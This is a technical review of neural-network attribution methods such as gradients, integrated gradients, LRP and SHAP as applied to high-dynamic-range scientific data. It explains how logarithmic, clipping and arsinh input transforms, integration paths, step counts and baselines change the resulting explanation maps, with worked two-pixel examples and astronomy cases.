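# Applying Image Explanation Methods to High-Dynamic-Range Scientific Data

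## What are attribution maps, and what is high-dynamic-range data?

An attribution map scores how much each input value of a neural network, such as each pixel of an image, contributed to one of the network's outputs. Computer scientists developed most attribution methods using photographs, where a map can show whether a network that labels a picture "dog" relied on the dog or on the lawn behind it. Astronomers, cosmologists and climate scientists now use the same methods on their own measurements and simulations. Many of these data have a high dynamic range, with the largest meaningful value thousands or even billions of times the smallest.

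Any gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe would have left a faint pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light telescopes can observe. In a recent example, *Map-Level Inference of Primordial Gravitational Waves from the CMB*, Lonappan, Bayer and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the strength of these waves, written r, from simulated sky maps at six frequencies. To find which parts of the maps the network used, they calculated how much the estimate of r would change with a small change in each pixel. This response varied more than a thousandfold across the sky. It was highest where the simulated telescope had looked longest, although the network had received no record of observing time. The maps at 93 GHz accounted for 77% of the total response.

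The result is plausible, since the 93 GHz maps have the least noise and little stray emission from our own Galaxy. However, Lonappan and colleagues point out that a frequency with a small share may still help the network subtract the Galaxy's emission. They describe their map as the local response of one prediction rather than a causal attribution. The difference between a local response and a causal attribution depends on how the methods work.

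### The main methods

Let x stand for the whole input, xᵢ for one of its values and f(x) for the single output number that needs explaining.

The simplest method takes the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures sensitivity: how fast the output f would rise or fall if the input value xᵢ rose slightly. Software computes it by running the network forward on the input and then working back through the layers.

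Input×gradient multiplies that response by the value itself, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, where f is a weighted sum of the inputs, the product is exactly the amount that xᵢ adds to the sum. In a neural network, it only approximates the contribution of xᵢ relative to an all-zero input.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, makes the starting point explicit. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that xᵢ has travelled:

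Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it means that each score is a share of that difference. For scientific data, the choice of baseline is seldom obvious.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and the connection from j to neuron k has weight wⱼₖ, then j contributed zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to k, and j receives the same proportion of the relevance R that k holds:

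Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) Rₖ

In this basic form, no relevance is lost between layers, so the final map divides the output among the inputs. LRP is a family of rules, some of which favour positive contributions or drop negative ones. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that in a plain network of ReLU units (units that turn negative values into zero), the basic rule gives results close to input×gradient.

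SHAP borrows from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose f(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S have their real values and baseline values fill in the rest. With n inputs, the score of xᵢ is

Aᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets that leave out i. In words: switch the inputs on one by one, note how much the output changes when the turn of xᵢ comes, and average over every possible order. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has far too many orders to try, so practical versions approximate. SHAP satisfies completeness too, yet it can divide the same total differently from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function whose output is the smaller of two inputs. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credits the whole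 output to the first input, while the Shapley rule gives each input one half. They admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

Occlusion needs no gradients. The researcher covers one patch of the image, runs the network again, records how far the output falls, and moves on to the next patch. LIME covers many random combinations of patches and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Each patch's coefficient in that model is its score. Both methods measure how much the output falls when a region is hidden, so the choice of fill affects the scores. *Sky Monitor AI* (2026) describes networks that sort night-sky images into clear and cloudy. A grey patch resembles a cloud, so the researchers covered each patch with a strongly blurred copy of itself.

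Grad-CAM stops short of the individual pixels. The book chapter *Saliency Maps* sets out the recipe. Take the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids recording where in the image the network found some learned pattern. Weight each one by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and add them up:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The resulting map shows which broad regions supported the chosen class. The final ReLU removes all evidence against that class, which can leave the map blank. This happened for one network in *Sky Monitor AI* on cloudy frames, which suggests that the network chooses "cloudy" when it finds no signs of a clear sky. The researchers then computed maps without the final ReLU, which kept the evidence both for and against the class.

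### Sensitivity and attribution

A gradient describes how the output would change if an input value changed, while an attribution describes how much the current value contributed to the output. People often call both "saliency maps", and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show that an input's gradient can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark the input as irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Conversely, input×gradient gives no credit to an input whose value is zero, however strongly the output would react if it changed.

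Higgs and colleagues measured the disagreement on a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, three equations that weather scientists have long used as a model of chaos. They compared the maps at 500 points. Gradient maps were almost uncorrelated with maps from the input×gradient and LRP group, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to 0.35 at most. The system has only three inputs and the exact figures will not carry over to images, but there is no obvious reason for the two kinds of map to agree better there.

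The confusion matters in practice. Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Difference?*, trained a network to tell supernovae and other real changes in the sky from image artefacts, using a new image and an older reference image of the same spot. In most cases, more than half of the total gradient fell on the reference image, which does not contain the new object. They find this somewhat counter-intuitive and suggest that the reference image shows the surroundings better because it is sharper. Another reason may be that a network that subtracts one image from the other responds equally strongly to a change in either, so a sensitivity map will highlight both.

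### What the methods inherit from photographs

None of the formulas above is specific to photographs. The conventions around them are.

An ordinary digital photograph stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and some methods depend on that narrow range. SmoothGrad, for example, cleans up a gradient map by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps. *Saliency Maps* gives the recommended noise level as 10% to 20% of the difference between the smallest and largest pixel values. On a photograph, this noise appears as grain. If the values run into the thousands but the interesting structure lies within ten units of zero, noise at this level hides the structure completely.

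A black pixel in a photograph usually means that there is nothing to see, so Sundararajan and colleagues propose a black image as the baseline for object recognition. In scientific data, zero can mean several things, sometimes within one file. In the CMB maps of Lonappan and colleagues, 11,523 pixels outside the survey area are exactly zero because no telescope looked there. Inside the area, measurements can be positive or negative, and a value near zero is a measurement like any other.

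In a photograph, a step of ten grey levels is visible in both a shadow and a bright sky, so one colour scale works for the whole picture. In particle detector data, ten extra counts may double the value of a faint pixel but make no noticeable difference to a bright one.

Finally, a person who looks at a photograph knows what is in it. In one example from *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a picture of a dog next to a book as a greyhound. Grad-CAM highlights only the book, so any reader can see that something is wrong with either the network or the map. Nobody can look at a map of cosmic matter and see which patch a network should have used to estimate the average density of the universe.

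### What scientific data look like

*Interactive Segmentation and Visualization for Tiny Objects in Multi-megapixel Images* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes software for 16-bit telescope images, which ordinary picture viewers cannot show properly. The software first compresses the values to 8 bits, or 256 levels, using one of several scales, including linear, square-root and logarithmic. The astronomer therefore sees one of many possible renderings. The objects of interest, traces of cosmic rays hitting the detector, are often just a few pixels wide in an image of several million pixels. According to Acero-Cuellar and colleagues, most pixels typically have low values because they show empty sky, while a few are at or near the detector's maximum. Those few sometimes contain most of the information.

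In *Toward automated detection of light echoes in synoptic surveys*, Li, Bianco and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find light echoes, which are reflections of old stellar explosions off clouds of dust. They used difference images, made by subtracting one telescope image from another so that everything constant should cancel out. The pixel values ran from about −10,000 to 5,000, but about 95% of them lay between −10 and 10. The remaining 5% made the full range several hundred times wider. Imperfect subtraction of bright stars leaves strong residues in such images, while the echoes are faint.

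Maps of matter have no negative values but an even longer tail. *The CAMELS Multifield Dataset* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues, 2021) presents a large collection of maps from simulated universes, each 256 × 256 pixels and about 100 million light years across. In a map of total matter, a pixel holds the mass of all the gas, dark matter, stars and black holes in a thin slice of space, divided by the pixel's area. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) distinguishes voids, with less than about a quarter of the mean density, from halos, the dense clumps in which galaxies form, with more than about a hundred times the mean. The voids look black on a linear scale but are still informative. Other simulated quantities span an even wider range. The maps in *From EMBER to FIRE* (2021), which predicts ordinary matter from dark matter,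 cover more than nine orders of magnitude.

### Input transforms and the two-pixel example

Researchers almost always apply an input transform to such numbers before feeding them to a network. The transform converts raw units (such as counts or solar masses per area) into the model units that the network receives. Four transforms are common, and many projects combine them.

Clipping replaces values below a lower limit with that limit, and values above an upper limit with the upper limit. Li and colleagues clipped their difference images to [−10, 10], which makes a pixel value of 11 identical to one of 5,000 in the network's input. Losing that difference is reasonable when looking for faint echoes but bad when measuring bright stars.

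Standardising subtracts the mean m and divides by the standard deviation s:

u = (x − m)/s

Li and colleagues clipped their data, then centred and rescaled the values. Centring and rescaling do not change the shape of the distribution, so a long tail stays long. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues used a variant for their telescope images that mapped the interval from three standard deviations below the mean to three above it onto the range 0 to 1, and let extreme pixels fall outside that range.

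The logarithm does shorten the tail. Because the logarithm of zero does not exist, the usual form is

u = log(1 + x)

which leaves an empty pixel at zero. *Super-resolving Dark Matter Halos using Generative Deep Learning* (2021) applies it, with a tiny constant added, to simulated matter in which most cells are empty. *MillimeterDL* (2021) combines two steps to bring together sky maps with very different ranges, one running from −1.5 to 1.5 and another from 0 to 852 microkelvin: a logarithm for the long-tailed maps, followed by standardising.

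For data with negative values log(1 + x) fails, and many astronomers turn to the inverse hyperbolic sine. Paillassa, Bertin and Bouy (2019), in *MAXIMASK and MAXITRACK*, subtract the sky background b, divide by the standard deviation σ of the background noise, and take

u = arsinh((x − b)/σ), where arsinh(z) = ln(z + √(z² + 1))

They also add a small random offset before dividing, so that the network does not depend on a perfect background estimate. The function is nearly linear around zero and logarithmic for large positive and negative values. A pixel one noise unit above the background becomes 0.88, a pixel ten units above becomes 3.0, and a pixel a thousand units above becomes only 7.6.

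A small example shows why networks train better on such values. Suppose pixel A has 9 counts and pixel B has 99,999. Their dynamic range, the ratio of the larger to the smaller, is about 11,000. During training, the correction to a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. With raw counts and the same error signal, a weight attached to B would therefore move about 11,000 times as far in one step as a weight attached to A, and no single step size suits both. If the input is instead u = log₁₀(1 + count), A becomes 1 and B becomes 5, so the corrections differ by a factor of five. *From EMBER to FIRE* likewise advises that training is simpler when the values are of order 1, and Paillassa and colleagues report that compressing the range helps their networks converge.

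The same two pixels also show the difference between sensitivity and attribution. Suppose the network has learned to add its inputs, f = u_A + u_B, so that the output is 6. The gradient is 1 for both pixels, because a small change in either u has the same effect. Input×gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and occlusion with zero as the fill value all give 1 to A and 5 to B, which add up to the output. All of these scores are in model units, though. Scores for the raw counts would be different, because the output depends on the counts through a logarithm.

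## Why does taking the logarithm of the data change the explanation?

When a network is trained on log₁₀(1 + count), its gradients are with respect to the log values, but the scientist who reads the explanation usually thinks in counts, because the detector measured counts. The chain rule converts these gradients to gradients with respect to counts, and the conversion can reverse the ranking of the pixels.

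### The same gradient in two sets of units

Let x be the count in a pixel and u = log₁₀(1 + x) the value that the network receives. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂u × du/dx = ∂f/∂u × 1/[(1 + x) ln 10]

where ln 10 ≈ 2.303. The gradient in raw units is therefore the gradient in model units divided by (1 + x) ln 10. This divisor grows with the count, since one extra count raises the logarithm of a faint pixel much more than that of a bright one.

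In the earlier two-pixel example, A has 9 counts, B has 99,999, and the model is f = u_A + u_B. Both gradients are 1 in model units. The divisor is 10 × 2.303 ≈ 23 for A and 100,000 × 2.303 ≈ 230,000 for B. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value in the same units gives two more sets of scores.

| Score | Pixel A | Pixel B | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, raw units | 0.043 | 0.0000043 | Change in output per extra count |
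| Gradient, model units | 1 | 1 | Change in output when 1 + count grows tenfold |
| Input×gradient, raw units | 0.39 | 0.43 | Response to a proportional change in the count |
| Input×gradient, model units | 1 | 5 | Contribution relative to an empty pixel |

The same model and input thus give four different answers, none of which contains an error: A ahead by a factor of 10,000, a tie, B ahead by a tenth, and B ahead by a factor of five.

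The third row deserves a second look, because people often use input×gradient as a cheap attribution. Substituting the chain rule gives

x × ∂f/∂x = [x/(1 + x)] × (1/ln 10) × ∂f/∂u

For any pixel with more than a few dozen counts, x/(1 + x) is almost 1, so the score is about 0.434 times the model-unit gradient and is no longer multiplied by the pixel's brightness. Input×gradient computed in raw units is therefore a sensitivity map, except in the faintest pixels. Its scores add up to 0.83 here, while the output is 6.

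On a real image, the raw-unit gradient has the most visible side effect. Suppose a cosmologist feeds a network the plain logarithm of the matter density. Then du/dx is 400 times larger in a void at a quarter of the mean density than in a halo at a hundred times the mean. The network would have to respond 400 times as strongly to the halo for the two to look equal on the map. A raw-unit gradient map of such data will therefore tend to highlight the emptiest regions, almost regardless of what the network has learned.

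Many researchers get one of the two maps without deliberately choosing it. Automatic differentiation returns the gradient with respect to whatever array the user passes in. The map is in model units if a preparation script takes the logarithm and saves the result, and in raw units if the logarithm is the first layer of the network. Two teams could therefore publish opposite maps from the same trained weights. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. This property does not rule out the disagreement, because a function of u and a function of x do not have the same inputs.

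Layer-wise relevance propagation is less affected. Each u depends on only one x, so the basic rule assigns all of u's relevance to that x, and the scores stay at 1 and 5 wherever the logarithm is applied.

### Clipping, standardising and arsinh

The same conversion applies to other transforms, with a different du/dx. Standardising divides every gradient by the same constant s, which leaves the pattern of the map unchanged. But if each frequency band or detector channel has its own s, the conversion changes how the channels compare with one another.

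Clipping has a stronger effect because it can make the gradient exactly zero. With the clipping limits of Li and colleagues, −10 and 10, a pixel with a raw value of 5,000 enters the network as 10, as would a pixel with a value of 4,999 or 5,001. Hence du/dx = 0, and both the raw-unit gradient and the raw-unit input×gradient are zero, however strongly the network responds to u. Sundararajan and colleagues show that a gradient can vanish using the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which clips x at an upper limit of 1.

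Here too, a pixel with zero gradient can still affect the prediction. Replacing the pixel with an empty one changes u from 10 to 0, which may change the prediction a great deal. On a raw-unit gradient map, a saturated star that determines the prediction looks the same as a patch of sky that has no effect on it.

With u = arsinh(z), where z = (x − b)/σ is the distance from the sky background b in units of the noise σ, the derivative is

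du/dx = 1/[σ√(1 + z²)]

Near the background, the conversion factor is about 1/σ, so the two maps differ only by a constant, as with standardising. Far above or below the background, it approaches 1/|x − b|, as with the logarithm. The conversion shrinks the gradient tenfold at z = 10 and a thousandfold at z = 1,000. Because Paillassa and colleagues take σ from each image's own background, the factor varies between images as well as between pixels. A raw-unit map from a noisy camera is therefore fainter overall.

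### Integrated gradients and the shape of the path

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions after a change of units, as long as the change is linear, because it multiplies each gradient by a distance in the same units. This property is called affine scale invariance. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) illustrates it with temperature, where a feature should receive the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) contains a short proof that integrated gradients has it. Going from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every distance by 9/5 and every gradient by 5/9, so the two factors cancel. The baseline has to be converted along with the data, which is easy to forget when a transform subtracts a constant.

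The factors also cancel for the logarithm at each point of the path, but the path changes, because points on a straight line in u lie on a curve in x. Choosing units for integrated gradients therefore means choosing a path. A calculation within a proof in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) shows that integrating along a path in transformed coordinates gives the same scores as integrating in the original coordinates along that path mapped back.

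The choice has no effect for some models. With f = u_A + u_B and an all-zero baseline, the gradient for A depends only on A, so A's score is the rise in u_A from the baseline to the input. This is 1 on any path, and B's score is likewise 5.

Now let the model multiply its inputs, f = u_A × u_B, so that the output is 1 × 5 = 5. On a straight path in model units, u_A = α and u_B = 5α as α runs from 0 to 1:

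A: ∫₀¹ u_B (du_A/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ 5α dα = 2.5

B: ∫₀¹ u_A (du_B/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ 5α dα = 2.5

On a straight path in raw counts, the pixels hold 9α and 99,999α counts, and A's score becomes

∫₀¹ log₁₀(1 + 99,999α) × 9/[(1 + 9α) ln 10] dα ≈ 4.255

which leaves 0.745 for B. The faint pixel now receives 85% of the credit instead of half.

On the raw path, u_B rises well before u_A. One hundredth of the way along, B already has 1,000 counts and u_B has reached 3, while A has 0.09 counts and u_A is only 0.04. Because the model multiplies u_A and u_B, B's early rise adds almost nothing to the output. By the time u_A rises, u_B is close to its maximum, so most of the credit goes to A.

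Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the general rule that the total depends only on where the path starts and ends, but the individual shares depend on the route. They do not regard this dependence on the route as an error, since the problem has no unique solution without further assumptions.

### What economists already knew

Economists met the same difficulty when dividing the cost of a shared project, for which they use a formula identical to integrated gradients, the Aumann–Shapley method. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed that cost shares should survive essentially any increasing change of the measuring scale, a property he called ordinality, and noted that Aumann–Shapley lacks it. Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, repeat an example of his in which the cost of travelling from two places to a common destination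 is

C = t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂

where t₁ and t₂ are distances. With both distances equal to 1 the cost is 3, and the shares are 5/3 and 4/3. If the second journey is instead expressed in hours, equal to the square root of the distance, the formula becomes t₁ + t₂ + t₁t₂. The cost is still 3, but each place now pays 3/2.

The Shapley value does have the property. It uses only the outputs for inputs that are fully on or fully off, and a change of scale turns on into on and off into off. For f = u_A × u_B it gives 2.5 to each pixel in any units. Occlusion is equally unaffected, provided the fill value is the same physical quantity in both cases. (An average taken in counts and an average taken in logarithms are different quantities.)

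This independence has a price. As Wang and Zhu explain, Aumann–Shapley is the only method that satisfies scale invariance and three other conditions:

- The scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores.
- An input that never affects the output gets nothing.
- If the output depends only on the total of the inputs, each input is credited in proportion to its size.

No method can satisfy both these three and ordinality. Suppose a model measures total light by outputting log₁₀(1 + x_A + x_B), and pixel A supplies 0.009% of that light. Integrated gradients computed in counts also attributes 0.009% of the output to A. The Shapley value attributes 10% to A, because A is added first in half of the possible orders and is then credited with the output's entire rise from 0 to 1. An astronomer who thinks of light as additive will prefer the 0.009% share.

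Theorems about integrated gradients do not settle which scale to use either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But a path that is straight in log counts also does this, since two pixels with equal counts and equal baselines stay equal along it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, discuss counterexamples to the original argument and restore uniqueness by adding affine scale invariance. Their result singles out the straight line for a given choice of inputs, and it applies equally well to counts and to logarithms of counts.

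Some newer variants depend on units even more. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide each small change in the output among the inputs, using weights computed from the gradient. One of them, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), uses the squared gradients as weights. For the sum f = u_A + u_B, ordinary integrated gradients always gives 1 to A and 5 to B. IDGI gives 3 to each on the straight path in model units. In raw units, the gradient for B drops sharply within the first few counts, so IDGI gives about 5.85 to A and 0.15 to B.

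### Too few steps

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) used 50 for their photographs in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*.

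Fifty steps are far too few for a straight path in raw counts. Take the simplest possible model, f = u_B, whose only correct score is 5. Dividing the path into 50 equal steps and evaluating the gradient at the middle of each gives

99,999 × (1/50) × Σₖ 1/[(1 + 99,999(k − ½)/50) ln 10] ≈ 2.55

with k running from 1 to 50. Nearly half of the score has vanished. The first midpoint lies at 1,000 counts, where u_B has already reached 3 out of 5. Over the whole first step u_B rises by 3.30, but the gradient at 1,000 counts accounts for only 0.87. The other 49 steps together lose less than 0.02.

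Adding steps improves the result slowly. With 300 steps it is 3.32, with 1,000 it is 3.83, and getting within 5% of the correct value of 5 takes nearly 14,000. In model units the gradient is constant, so a single step gives exactly 5. Anyone who needs the raw path can keep it but space the points evenly in the logarithm of the brightest pixel's value, and weight each term in the sum to match the spacing. This puts as many points between 10 and 100 counts as between 10,000 and 100,000.

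The error also distorts comparisons between pixels. For f = u_A + u_B, the same 50 steps give A the correct score of 1.00 but give B only 2.55 instead of 5, so A's share of the total rises from 17% to 28%. If the plotting script rescales every map to the same maximum, nobody will notice the error from the maps. A completeness check will catch it, because the scores add up to 3.55 when the output has risen by 6.

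The explanation can fail completely when the data are clipped. With a clip at 10 and a pixel value of 5,000, only the first 0.2% of the raw path has a non-zero gradient. If the path is sampled at 50 midpoints, the first is at a pixel value of 50, already beyond the clip, so every gradient in the sum is zero and the pixel gets a score of 0 instead of 10.

The weighted methods in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, on the other hand, divide up the measured change in the output at each step with weights that add up to 1. Their scores therefore sum to the right total even with one step, however wrong the individual shares may be, so a correct total doesn't mean there are enough steps. A better test is to double the number of steps and compare the two maps.

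### Images that no telescope could take

All these calculations assume that the gradients along the path are meaningful, but the points between a baseline and a real image may not resemble any image the network was trained on.

With an all-zero baseline, a straight path in counts dims the whole image evenly, but the dimmed images have less noise than real, shorter exposures of the same brightness. The random scatter of a photon count is about the square root of the count, so a pixel with 10,000 counts fluctuates by about 100, or 1%. An exposure one hundredth as long would collect about 100 counts with a scatter of 10, or 10%. Multiplying the original image by 0.01 also gives 100 counts, but with a scatter of 1, which is still 1%. The scaled image is therefore ten times too smooth for its brightness, and it also contains fractional counts.

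A straight path in log counts produces even stranger images. Halfway along, pixel A has 2.2 counts and pixel B has 315, so B is 146 times as bright as A instead of 11,000 times. Faint structure is brighter relative to the bright sources, as if someone had turned down the contrast. The noise is even less realistic. A pixel that started with 10,000 counts now has about 99, with a scatter of about 0.5, where a real exposure would have a scatter of 10.

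Neither path is clearly safer. The raw path keeps the relative brightness of the sources, which helps if the training set contains exposures of many lengths. However, pixel B is above 10,000 counts for 90% of that path, so little of the path covers the faint range, where the network's response may change most. The model path gives each factor of ten in counts the same length but distorts the contrast.

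A network may respond to unnaturally smooth images in ways unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. Checking completeness does not detect this problem, because the scores add up correctly even when every intermediate image is unrealistic. A researcher with a simulator can test for it by generating realistic short exposures of the same scene and comparing the network's outputs on them with its output on the scaled-down image. If the outputs differ widely, the gradients in that part of the path reflect extrapolation beyond realistic images.

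### Model units or raw units?

The reasons for using model units are mostly practical. The network computes with them, its response to them is usually smoother, and integrated gradients needs far fewer steps. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients to any transformed version of the input, provided the transform is differentiable and can be undone. Clipping cannot be undone, because once 5,000 is clipped to 10, the original value is lost. For clipped data, an explanation in model units at least describes what reached the network.

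Raw units have the advantage of not depending on the choice of preprocessing. Suppose one group trains on logarithms and another on arsinh values, and the two networks happen to give the same output for every image. Their gradient maps will be identical in raw units but different in model units. Even log(1 + x) depends on the unit of x, because the 1 stays fixed when x is rescaled. If the files store counts in thousands, pixels A and B become 0.009 and 99.999, and their transformed values are 0.004 and 2.0 instead of 1 and 5.

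Some scientific questions also need raw units. For example, a team planning its next observations needs to know which pixel's measurement error affects the result most. This effect can be estimated by multiplying each pixel's raw-unit gradient by the expected error in its count. For f = u_A + u_B, this gives 0.043 × 3 = 0.13 for A and 0.0000043 × 316 = 0.0014 for B. The uncertainty in the output comes almost entirely from the faint pixel, A, although the bright pixel, B, contributes five times as much to the output.

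The choice is wider than these two. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, argue that explanations should use features scientists can interpret, even if the network never received them. Their network estimates the density of matter in the universe from the pixels of simulated mass maps. They treat the inverse transform, which converts spatial frequencies to pixels, and the trained network as one function, and attribute its output to those frequencies without retraining. The most important frequencies matched the size of galaxy clusters, which are known to be very sensitive to that density.

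Switching from pixels to frequencies changes less than taking a logarithm does. The Fourier transform is linear, so a straight path in frequencies passes through the same images as a straight path in pixels, and only the way credit is divided changes. The logarithm is nonlinear, so a straight path in log values passes through different images as well.

Kechris and colleagues show how much the choice of features can affect a test. They removed the highest-scoring 3% of features from the input to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Removing frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, and removing time points changed it by 10. The comparison is not quite fair, because removing a single frequency alters the entire signal rather than one moment of it. In their benchmarks, no single transform was best on every dataset. They also warn that a badly chosen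 transform can produce clean-looking but misleading maps.

Sensitivity can be expressed as the change in output per count, per percent, or per factor of ten. It makes sense to choose the units that fit the question and print them on the colour bar. The chain rule converts one into another with little work. For positive data, the response to a 1% change is often the easiest to discuss, because it does not depend on whether the file stores counts or thousands of counts.

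For integrated gradients, a straight path in model units is a reasonable default because it takes little compute and is numerically stable. Computing the raw-count path as well, with suitably spaced steps, is worthwhile. If the model only adds up separate contributions from its pixels, the two maps will match. If the maps differ greatly, the output depends on combinations of pixels, as in u_A × u_B, and there is no uniquely right way to divide the credit between them. It is then safer to report one score for the pixels as a group.

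Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to publish each attribution map with the assumptions behind it. For data with a high dynamic range, these include the exact transform and its constants, whether the gradient was taken before or after the transform, the baseline, the path, the number of steps, and the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. If the transform clips, readers also need to know which pixels it clipped, since a zero there means something different from a zero elsewhere.

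## Which value should stand for "nothing there"?

An attribution method divides up the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, so its scores depend on both. Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice of baseline in the question "Compared to what?", which arises even for very simple models. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, take the weighted sum f = Σ wᵢxᵢ as an example. Compared with a baseline value x′ᵢ, xᵢ contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the seemingly obvious answer, wᵢxᵢ, assumes a baseline of zero.

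In the two-pixel example (9 and 99,999 counts, with f = u_A + u_B), a baseline of zero counts gives +1 to A and +5 to B. If the sky itself produces about 99 counts per pixel and a researcher uses this background as the baseline, its value in model units is 2, so A scores 1 − 2 = −1 and B scores 5 − 2 = +3. A's score changes sign, but both scores are correct, because A raises the output compared with an empty pixel and lowers it compared with ordinary sky.

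| Baseline for both pixels | Value in model units | Pixel A | Pixel B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 counts | 0 | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| 99 counts (sky background) | 2 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 999 counts (average of the two logarithms) | 3 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 50,004 counts (average of the two counts) | 4.70 | −3.70 | +0.30 | −3.40 |

This model only adds its inputs, so the path from baseline to image makes no difference, and all the changes come from the baseline.

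### What zero means in scientific data

Cui and Fan (2026) defend the usual baseline for photographs, an all-black image, in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people implicitly describe a picture by comparison with black, and that pixel values start from zero for both people and models. However, the object detector they study still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image. Other baselines can also work better. In a test on 500 photographs, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a quality score for integrated gradients of 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

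In scientific data, the meaning of a zero input depends on the input transform. After log(1 + x), zero still means zero counts. This is a natural baseline for a particle detector, where a pixel can be truly empty, but an empty pixel then always scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts medical risk from blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, yet a zero baseline would give it no credit for the prediction. Likewise, a network may recognise a cosmic void by its emptiness, but a map with an empty baseline cannot show this.

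After the arsinh transform with background subtraction, a value of zero represents the sky background. Suppose the background is 100 counts and its noise is 10. Zero counts then become arsinh(−10) ≈ −3.0 in model units. If a network adds up its pixels and the baseline is zero counts, every pixel of blank sky scores about +3.0. A star pixel a thousand noise units above the background scores 7.6 + 3.0 = 10.6, less than four blank pixels combined. With the background as the baseline, blank pixels score about zero and the star pixel scores 7.6.

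After standardising, zero means the dataset mean. Higgs and colleagues note that for weather data this is often the climatology, the long-term average for a place and perhaps a time of year. Climatology is usually a sensible reference, although people can easily adopt it without noticing. The mean is a less natural reference for counts with a long tail, because a few bright pixels pull it far above most of the others. Taking the logarithm before standardising makes zero the average logarithm, which in the table corresponds to 999 counts rather than 50,004.

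The mean may also be unrealistic. Averaging thousands of galaxy images produces a smooth blob that resembles none of them. Higgs and colleagues warn that such a baseline may cause problems for a model trained on realistic states.

### The constant-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed how much can depend on the position of zero. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network for the shifted images. It had the same weights, but its first-layer biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) changed to

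b₂ = b₁ − w·m

where m is the shift, here −1 for every pixel. A first-layer neuron then receives w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁, exactly as before. The two networks therefore give the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%, and have the same gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that their explanations should also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

Gradient maps passed this test, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which look for the input patterns that activate neurons. Input×gradient failed because it multiplies an unchanged gradient by a changed input. In the original images, the black background is 0 and gets no score, while the white strokes are 1. After the shift, the background is −1 and the strokes are 0, so only the background can receive scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline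 also gave different maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was smoothing.

Integrated gradients did pass with a different baseline, an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. Shifting the data also shifts this minimum from 0 to −1, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same.

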